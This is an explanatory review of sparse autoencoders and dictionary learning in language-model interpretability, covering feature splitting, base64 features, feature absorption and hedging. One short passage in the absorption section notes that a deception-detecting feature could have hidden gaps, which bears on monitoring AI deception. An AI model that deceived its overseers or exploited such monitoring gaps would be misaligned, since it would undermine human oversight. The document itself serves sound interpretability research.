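# Unanticipated structure found by sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

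## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as an unanticipated finding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each entry stands for. SAEs are one form of dictionary learning, a method older than language models. They spread from 2023 onwards through mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that apply them to language.

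Nobody gives an SAE a list of concepts to look for, so its output can include things its makers did not expect. Researchers have reported a fair number of these, including broad features that split into finer ones, weekdays arranged in a circle, and a graded scale of scientific uncertainty. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is new structure and how much is a new description of concepts people already name. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed chiefly at breaking models down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work of more immediate use for AI safety.

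### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then revise in sequence. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation vector. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

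Each layer reads the token's current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total is the token's first vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

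In some layers, each number in a model's activations is the output of a single neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpreting the residual stream one number at a time is even less promising, because nothing about the architecture gives a single coordinate a meaning of its own. One could rotate all the stream's axes, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

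### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

If single coordinates don't correspond to concepts, directions in activation space might. Under the linear representation hypothesis, activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, one for each concept. The activation vector for a French text about law would contain some amount of a "French" direction plus some amount of a "law" direction. The idea owes much to an older observation about word vectors, that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

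A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model fits them in by using directions that are *almost* perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Concepts that share the space this way interfere with one another a little, but the interference is tolerable if only a few are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron has to take part in several concepts.

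Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to represent five invented features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. This experiment doesn't settle whether superposition explains real language models, and some results on single neurons and untrained networks are evidence against it.

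The linear hypothesis also has problems. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. They list reported counterexamples to the strong version, such as circles for weekdays and months, and spirals for the numbers in two-digit sums. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but finds plenty of evidence that some concepts behave roughly like directions. The weak version is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in a given counterexample.

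Even the counterexamples to the idea that each concept is a single direction are disputed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts lie on manifolds, curved low-dimensional shapes such as circles, so a single direction is the wrong unit for them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that an ordered circle of months can also emerge when a network compresses ordinary one-directional features. An SAE cannot settle this, because it returns a sparse sum of directions whatever the true structure is.

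### The equations

Let x be an activation vector with d numbers. The SAE has a dictionary of n entries, where n, the dictionary width, is usually much larger than d. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

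L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder first subtracts a learned baseline, b_pre. Each row of the matrix W_enc then scores how well the remainder matches one dictionary entry, and b_enc acts as a threshold by shifting the score up or down. ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The encoder outputs z, a list of n strengths, most of them zero.

The decoder uses z to compute x̂, the reconstruction of the original activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder scales each direction by its strength in z, sums the results, and adds back the baseline. A feature is one dictionary entry, meaning a direction together with how strongly it is active on each input. An atomic feature is a hypothesised basic unit from which the model builds its representations, whether or not any SAE finds it. Much of the argument in this field is about how often the features found by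 SAEs match atomic features.

The loss has two parts. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The L1 penalty, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The directions must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without improving the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Training adjusts the matrices and baselines to lower the average loss over many activation vectors, while the language model stays frozen. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

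The SAE's loss has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the vector. Bricken and colleagues therefore use a feature's effect on the model's output as an independent check.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, preferred a variant called TopK. Its encoder is z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the L1 penalty, so the loss is reconstruction error alone and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. They trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on activation vectors from GPT-4. An SAE's nominal width overstates what it has learned, because many features stop firing during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features were lost this way in some of their runs, but they reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary.

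### How the penalty shapes what turns up

A vector with two numbers is enough to see what sparsity does. Take (3, 4), and a dictionary that contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. There are two exact ways to rebuild the vector:

- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), at an L1 cost of 3 + 4 = 7
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), at an L1 cost of 5

The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the single combined direction has a smaller penalty, so its total loss is lower. In general, by the triangle inequality, strengths on directions of length one must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, which here is √(9 + 16) = 5. Only a direction pointing straight at the vector reaches that minimum.

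Suppose the first axis tracks how French a text is, the second tracks how legal it is, and the model handles the two separately. The sparsest description of a French contract is still a single "French legal text" feature. Whether the SAE learns that feature depends on how many dictionary entries it has. If it has only two and must also reconstruct plain French text at (3, 0) and English law at (0, 4), then, ignoring the baseline, only the two axes reconstruct all three vectors exactly. With a third entry, adding the combined direction makes the descriptions sparser on average, and this benefit grows with the frequency of French contracts in the data.

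TopK can still favour a combined direction over two separate ones. With k = 1, the combined direction reconstructs (3, 4) perfectly, whereas the better of the two axes leaves a squared error of 9. With k = 2 the two descriptions tie, but real activation vectors carry many concepts at once, so a combined feature frees a slot for something else. TopK does remove the bias that the L1 penalty introduces in feature strengths. Under that penalty with λ = 1, the best strength c for the combined direction minimises (5 − c)² + c, which gives 4.5 instead of the true value of 5.

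Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per vector could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible vector, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Good reconstruction and high sparsity are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary matches the model's own units. In the two-number case, no one could tell from the vector alone whether the model works with one direction or two.

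### Reading a feature and testing it

Researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. A language model now often writes the resulting label, which introduces its own biases. The label is a guess about when the feature fires and doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's behavior. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists intervening along the feature's direction as the other standard way to interpret it.

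Steering means changing a model's activation vectors along a chosen direction or path and watching how its behaviour changes. This tests whether a direction can affect the output. The best-known example uses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers increased the feature's activation, the chatbot brought up the bridge in its answers.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs. The model predicts "Paris" on a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" on a matching prompt about the Colosseum. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation vector at one layer and one token with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run.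 If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two cities, and if it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

### Searching with and without a target

Most work on what a model represents begins with a named concept. In this kind of targeted search, the researcher collects examples with and without the concept and trains a classifier, known as a probe, to distinguish them using the model's activation vectors. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this with decomposing the network first and describing the parts afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same contrast to defend SAEs. Simpler methods have often beaten SAEs at detecting or steering a concept specified in advance, but they argue that SAEs have the advantage when the task is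 to find a concept nobody could have specified beforehand.

People guide the search for features even though the training is unsupervised. They pick the model, the layer, the texts, the width and the sparsity, and then decide which of several thousand or several million features to look at. Bricken and colleagues published features from 90 dictionaries, concentrated on the 4,096 features of one of them, and examined a few of those in depth. Many procedures are more guided than drawing features at random from the dictionary but less guided than using a probe. For example, one can feed the model prompts on a chosen topic and see which features respond, or rank features by how well they predict some outcome. A deception feature found while browsing at random is a different kind of evidence from one found by searching for deception.

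### Four kinds of surprise

A finding is unanticipated only relative to someone's expectations, which can fail in different ways. The simplest surprise is that a concept is present at all. One of the labelled features that Peng and colleagues reproduce from a general text corpus is for the idea that everything is bigger in Texas. Although the idea is familiar, few people would have thought to train a probe for it.

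An expected concept can also take a surprising form. Lee and colleagues recount a case from a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Researchers expected the model to represent the board, but were surprised that it did so relative to the player to move. No SAE was involved, so a targeted search can also produce this kind of surprise if someone thinks to try a second set of labels.

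A third possibility is that a familiar concept plays an unexpected role, which is mostly what Peng and colleagues mean by an "unknown" concept. In their example, a researcher who already understands what surprise is discovers that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it.

The most ambitious claim would be that a feature represents a concept with no existing name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted their definition of a feature to allow for this, and imagined AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relying on a chemical structure that people do not yet understand. Such a feature would be hard to recognise, because the usual test is whether someone can describe what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. A feature for an unnamed concept may well fail that test and be mistaken for noise.

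### Four questions for each case

Given these distinctions, we can ask of any reported finding how guided the search was, which kind of surprise the finding was, whether the model uses the structure, and whether the finding remains after controls are applied.

When a feature has a striking picture or a neat label, the question most easily overlooked is whether the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which a probe can show, and using it to produce the output, which takes an intervention to show. Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the patched direction had one component that correlated with the concept but was disconnected from the output, and another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed a signal from the first to the second and changed the answer by a route the model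 had not been using. An intervention can also miss a feature the model does use, because a model with two routes to the same answer will still produce it when a feature on one route is removed.

Reconstruction error also complicates experiments that edit features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with their SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An experimenter who swaps in a reconstruction with one feature edited is measuring the effects of both the edit and the reconstruction error. Keeping the original vector and adding only the change in the features avoids this problem. The resulting vector is x + W_dec(z′ − z), where z′ is the edited list of feature strengths. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a behavioural change without adequate controls as weak evidence that a feature has a role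 in the model's computation, and a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways.

The right control depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature means something, its label should predict where the feature fires on texts that weren't used to write the label, including deliberately chosen near misses. If the claim is that training produced the structure, the comparison is an untrained network or a randomised dictionary. If the claim is that the SAE was needed to find the structure, the comparison is a simpler method given the same information. Finding the same feature in a second SAE shows that the procedure is stable, but two SAEs trained under the same penalty can share the same bias.

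## Base64 text and the splitting of features in a small model

In October 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which tested whether an SAE could extract interpretable features from a language model. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer, which they described as in some sense the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. The SAE found interpretable features. With a larger dictionary, features that had looked like single units split into several, and some of the new features marked distinctions that nobody had thought to look for.

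### The model and the checks

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block called the MLP processes each token separately. This model's residual stream had 128 dimensions, and its MLP had 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection strongly biased towards scientific writing, and then trained SAEs on the activations of the MLP neurons.

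A feature's effects are easy to read in a one-layer model because only a nearly linear step follows the MLP. That step produces the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. Multiplying a feature's direction by the step's weights shows which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. In a deeper model, later layers would complicate this. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the same linearity makes linear features more likely in this model than in larger ones.

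The researchers examined a few features closely. For each one, they wrote a formula that scored how likely a piece of text was to come from the context the feature was thought to represent, and compared the scores with the feature's activity. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. They also subtracted each feature from the activation vectors to see which predictions got worse, and held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10. With the Arabic feature held high, the model produced Arabic script.

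The researchers say they picked these features for being easy to analyse. For a broader sample, one member of the team rated 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Features were rated separately at different levels of activity, and their median score was 12.

That result comes from one rater on the team that built the method, but an outside researcher, Neel Nanda, soon got similar results on another one-layer model. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda reports that six of the first eight features examined seemed interpretable. This excludes about 60% of the dictionary's features, which fired extremely rarely and resisted interpretation. Oddly, nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction,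 and a second SAE with a different random seed learned that direction too.

### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 represents arbitrary data, such as an image or an encryption key, with 64 characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, + and /. An encoder splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes one character for each group. Three spaces, for example, become "ICAg", and a long base64 string looks like noise to a person.

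The 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues discuss the three among features that seemed like bugs, since it was unclear why one context should need several features.

Two of the three base64 features were fairly easy to tell apart, because one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. It was less obvious why the model would treat them differently, since any character can follow any other in a random base64 string. The team compared the two features' effects on the logits and found that they promoted largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature promoted digits much less. This difference comes from the tokenizer, which turns "89" into one token, so an "8"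 token is never followed by a "9" token. After a single-digit token, the model can therefore predict that the next token will not be a digit, even when the underlying data is random.

The third feature fired on some base64 strings but not others, with no evident rule. A co-author posting as thebasepoint (2023) describes how the team found the rule. Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that the feature responded strongly to "ICAg", which encodes three spaces. Chen then decoded the feature's examples, and every one was readable text, usually a snippet of code. The feature was responding to base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard character set for plain English text.

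In the published comparison, the ASCII feature's strongest examples all contain stretches that decode to text, and none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit features do. Decoding has to start at the right place in a group of four characters, so the team chose the stretch of each example that gave the most printable characters. This choice favours readable output, but it does not easily explain the difference between the features. The comparison is limited to the strongest examples, however, and only the letter feature received the full set of checks.

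Drawing this distinction would help a model predict the next token. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero, so three of the 24 bits in each four-character group are fixed. One falls in each of the first three characters, so each of those can take only 32 values instead of 64. Common sequences such as runs of spaces narrow the options further. Bricken and colleagues did not test which of these regularities the feature reflects.

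The team had already found a base64 neuron in an earlier model, and base64 features appeared so reliably in their dictionaries that a missing one was a sign that something had gone wrong. They were surprised, however, to find a division within base64 between strings that decode to text and strings that don't. Someone who had thought of this distinction could easily search for it by collecting base64 strings, decoding them, labelling each by whether the result is text, and training a probe. Nobody had a reason to do that until the SAE produced a feature that needed explaining. Still, Chen could recognise the feature only because the distinction was already familiar to programmers.

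### A hundred features for "the"

One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text, such as mathematical prose, machine learning texts or writing about gravitation. Bricken and colleagues write that they did not expect to find such features. They saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and punctuation marks.

These categories make more sense as predictions than as descriptions of the input, because the word after "the" usually begins a noun phrase, and the likely nouns depend on the subject.

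| Where "the" appears | Dictionary width | Words the feature makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical prose in general | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The feature for mathematical prose also fires on "this" and "special", which can come before the same nouns, so it is better described as "a mathematical noun phrase is coming" than as "the word 'the' in mathematics". Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in a one-layer model can be read in two ways, as a response to the current text and as making certain next tokens more likely.

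This explains what the features do, but not why the dictionary doesn't have separate features for "the" and for physics that are both active when both apply. Perhaps the model represents the two separately and the SAE merges them, as with the French contract in the previous section. Or the model itself may have a separate direction for the combination.

Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right, because separate features would make worse predictions. Suppose the "the" feature adds u(w) to the logit of each word w, and the physics feature adds v(w). Together they add u(w) + v(w), which raises the logits of words that tend to follow "the" and of words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics could give an extra boost to words that are likely only when both conditions hold, which the sum cannot do. This explains why combined features would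 be useful to a model, but it does not establish that this model uses them, and Bricken and colleagues concede that their L1 penalty may have pushed too far towards sparsity.

Splitting also explained a second apparent bug. Narrow dictionaries had many features that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These were puzzling because the model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using the MLP. In wider dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many features that fired on "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the output. The single feature seems to have been a coarser version of these.

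### Features that form chains

One feature can activate another by raising the probability of certain tokens. When the model produces one of those tokens, it activates the next feature. Bricken and colleagues compare the result to a finite state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. The shortest chain is a single base64 feature that promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are themselves plausible base64 and keep the feature active. Another chain alternates between two features, one for capital letters and one for underscores, to produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

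A longer chain produces HTML, the markup language of web pages. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists its main path:

1. A feature fires on the bracket that opens a tag and predicts the tag's name.
2. A second fires on the name and predicts the closing bracket.
3. A third fires on the closing bracket and predicts whitespace.
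4. A fourth fires on whitespace and predicts the opening of a new tag.

Following this loop would give something like `<div>`, a line break, some tabs and then `<span>`. The loop's four features come from the 512-feature dictionary, and even at that size the loop leaves out what happens when a tag contains a link or another attribute. Wider dictionaries split the features and make the system more complicated. They also contain chains of features for particular phrases. One chain seems to have memorised part of the wording "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears at the top of many open-source software files.

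The evidence for these chains is that each feature raises the probability of the tokens on which the next feature fires. The features are connected only through the text, so the comparison with an automaton doesn't mean that the model contains a machine for writing HTML. The model learned to predict one token at a time from data in which HTML follows these patterns, and Bricken and colleagues stress that it did not learn the features in order for them to work together.

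### What splitting might reveal about the model

Before the team described feature splitting, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had raised the problem of choosing the number of features without breaking a true feature into many parts. It proposed measuring the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the feature strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but sparser strengths take less, so the total might indicate the right size. It did so on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the answer. On the one-layer transformer, however, Bricken and colleagues found that the total generally didn't track how interpretable the features seemed, so they had no way to tell when a dictionary was large enough.

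They suggested that this might not matter much. They conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, many of them packed into tight clusters. A narrow dictionary has too few entries to separate the features in a cluster, so it covers each cluster with one broader feature. Widening the dictionary would then be like increasing the resolution of an image, and a narrow dictionary would be a usable summary of a wide one.

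The geometry is consistent with this. When the team plotted the feature directions from three dictionaries together, the base64 features from all three lay close to one another, and so did the Arabic ones. In the group's earlier toy networks, features had instead spread out roughly evenly, as in the pentagon described earlier. Bricken and colleagues suspect that features cluster mainly because related features have similar effects. The letter and digit features promote nearly the same tokens, so it makes sense for their directions to be close. The SAE's three base64 features have similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions are further apart, which helps to stop one from firing in place of another.

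Comparing feature splitting to increasing resolution slightly oversimplifies it. When the team traced features for technical writing through successively wider dictionaries, features merged as well as split, so the links between them did not form a tree. The links also depend on a similarity cut-off that the team chose partly to keep the diagram readable.

Some clusters may also keep splitting indefinitely as the dictionary widens. Bricken and colleagues speculate that a feature might be a manifold, such as a curve. An SAE would then cover the curve with short segments, and a wider dictionary could always use shorter ones, so there would be no correct number of features. The May 2023 notes explored the idea with a toy problem in which features lay around a circle, prompted by a vision network that used about ten neurons to cover the possible orientations of a curve. For language models this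 was still a conjecture in 2023, and the circles of weekdays and months were later evidence for it.

### Whether the model uses the separate features

There is strong evidence that the model uses its base64 features. Holding the letter feature high makes the model write base64, and the tokens the feature makes more likely match the texts on which it fires. The most similar single neuron has a correlation with it of only 0.18, so a search through the neurons would have missed it. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature with a correlation of 0.85. Across all 4,096 features in the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

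Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the model whose weights they had shuffled at random. It produced many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others that fired on arbitrary-looking subsets of code or mathematical markup, which they could not sensibly interpret. They concluded that training had created structure beyond what was already in the text. Yet when Anthropic's language model Claude labeled the features and used the labels to predict where they would fire, the shuffled network's features had the higher median score. A feature that fires on every "span" is very easy to describe, so high scores for automated labels are poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

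These checks don't establish whether the division into three comes from the model or from the SAE. The second SAE had the same width and penalty, so these settings could have produced the same division in both. Wider dictionaries preserve more of the layer's function. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with 131,072 in one run, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that the division comes from the model. The digit feature offers the best evidence for a separate role, because its effect on the output differs from the letter feature's in a way that can be traced to the tokenizer.

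A causal test would help show whether split features do different jobs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, discusses a similar split in the larger model GPT-2 small but identifies no study establishing that those features do different jobs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses the base64 case as its example and argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so a broad feature would split this way whether or not the model kept its parts separate.

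## Whether split features belong to the model or to the tool

When a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several, the new features may be the model's own units, as Bricken and colleagues were inclined to think. Alternatively, the SAE may have created them by combining atomic features that the model keeps separate, because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty.

Till (2024) argued for the second reading in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, a few months after the base64 results came out. Suppose a model has three atomic features: two common ones that often occur together, and a rare one. An SAE with three entries could learn all three, but it could also learn the two common ones and their combination, and miss the rare one. If the combination occurs often enough and the sparsity penalty is strong enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the error on the rare feature.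 Adding entries may not fix this, because the two common features can occur together in many proportions, and the SAE can use each new entry for a different proportion.

Splitting would follow because a narrow dictionary has room only for the most frequent combinations, and a wider one can add rarer ones. Combinations involving "the" would all contain the same "the" direction, so they would lie close together. Clusters of similar features therefore don't help us choose between the two readings.

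Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises features for pointing in similar directions. If the model's own units were tightly clustered, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. One reader tried it on a one-layer model and reported in the comments on Till's post that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active features. This one quick run suggests that an SAE can do without many of its near-parallel directions, but not that the replacements are the units the model uses.

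### Feature absorption in a spelling task

Showing that an SAE obscures a unit requires a concept whose presence anyone can check. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, prompts that stated the first letters of a few words ("tartan", T; "mirth", M) and had it supply the letter for a new word, such as "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then took SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model, and for each letter picked the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

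Each letter had one or two obvious candidate features, but no SAE matched the probes. One feature at layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of true cases it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. The feature fired on many S-words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

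The letter information was still present in the "short" feature. That feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" information. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's preference for the right letter dropped far more than when they zeroed any other feature. They then removed only the part of its direction along the probe and repeated the test, and the large effect disappeared. So the model does use the letter information on "short", but the SAE represents it in the feature for the word instead of the feature for the letter.

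"A is for Absorption" distinguishes what it calls feature absorption from a milder kind of splitting. One of the paper's SAEs had separate features for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a small l. This split does little harm because anyone who reads the two labels can recombine the features. An absorbed feature's label is wrong for scattered inputs, and the texts on which the feature fires most strongly don't show which ones.

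To estimate how common this is, the team counted words on which the probe was right, no feature for the letter fired, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest causal effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK versions they trained on other small models. The rate rose with width and sparsity. The measured rate is probably too low, because the count leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed letter or where the letter feature still fires weakly. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

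A feature for deceptive behaviour could have the same kind of gaps as a first-letter feature. A word's first letter is easy to check without an SAE, but someone relying on the other feature to warn of deception would not know where its gaps were.

### Why the penalty favours the gap

A small example shows where the gap comes from. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one, with a for "starts with L" and b for "lion". The word "lamp" gives the vector a, and "lion" gives a + b. An SAE with the entries a and b rebuilds "lion" at an L1 cost of 1 + 1 = 2. Now replace the second entry with c = (a + b)/√2, which also has length one:

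- "lamp" = 1 × a, at a cost of 1, as before
- "lion" = √2 × c, at a cost of about 1.41

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, but the one with c has an L1 penalty 0.59 lower whenever "lion" appears. To get this reduction, the SAE has to keep the letter feature from firing on "lion". An encoder row of a − b does that, since it gives 1 on "lamp" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion". In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the penalty falls from 2 to 1, but they leave the combined direction longer than one. Holding it to length one, as L1 training normally does, makes the reduction smaller but doesn't remove it.

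Training can also produce absorption gradually. If the second entry contains a fraction δ of the letter direction, the total sparsity penalty for "lion" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so each increase in δ lowers the loss.

Unlike the combined "French legal text" feature in the first section, c requires no extra dictionary entry. "Lion" always starts with L, so the SAE loses nothing by dropping the pure "lion" direction.

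Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with four known perpendicular features and an SAE with four entries. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature (the specific one) could fire only alongside another (the general one), absorption appeared in that pair and did not affect the other two. Absorption was weaker with less regular data. When the general feature varied somewhat in strength, the SAE's version of it fired at about 0.2 instead of 1 in cases where both features were present, as a kind of correction. Some absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

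### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption may get worse as dictionaries widen, but narrowing them introduces a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few entries mixes correlated features together. This mixing is caused by the reconstruction error, not by the sparsity penalty that causes absorption.

Suppose the SAE has only one entry for the directions a and b, and a occurs alone in 30% of vectors and together with b in another 10%. An entry pointing exactly along a reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses b in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the entry about 17 degrees towards b adds a small error on the first group but greatly reduces the error on the second, so the average falls to about 0.07. The best single feature is therefore a mixture of "starts with L" and "lion". A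 stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixing, because the tilted feature fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one.

Hedging requires only that features be correlated, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the SAE mixes a negative amount of one into the latent for the other. Since practically every concept in language is correlated with some other, Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in SAEs.

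To measure hedging, the researchers added 64 entries to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the new entries. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, they should now lose those parts, so the researchers measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. They did this at widths from 128 to 65,536. Hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but every SAE showed some. In one case they added a single feature, which came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

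One design meant to prevent absorption, the matryoshka SAE, nests small dictionaries inside a large one and trains each to reconstruct the vector on its own. If a general feature fails to fire where it should, reconstruction error rises in the small dictionaries. But the small dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Absorption and hedging push the general feature's encoder in opposite directions, and Chanin and colleagues made them roughly cancel in a toy example by giving the inner dictionary less weight. The same adjustment improved several benchmark scores in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, though the researchers do not expect any single weighting to suit every feature.

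### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Researchers had hoped that SAEs would converge on a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly on eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, a method from Bussmann and Leask's earlier *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. The reconstruction error falls if an added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rises if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction then contains it twice.

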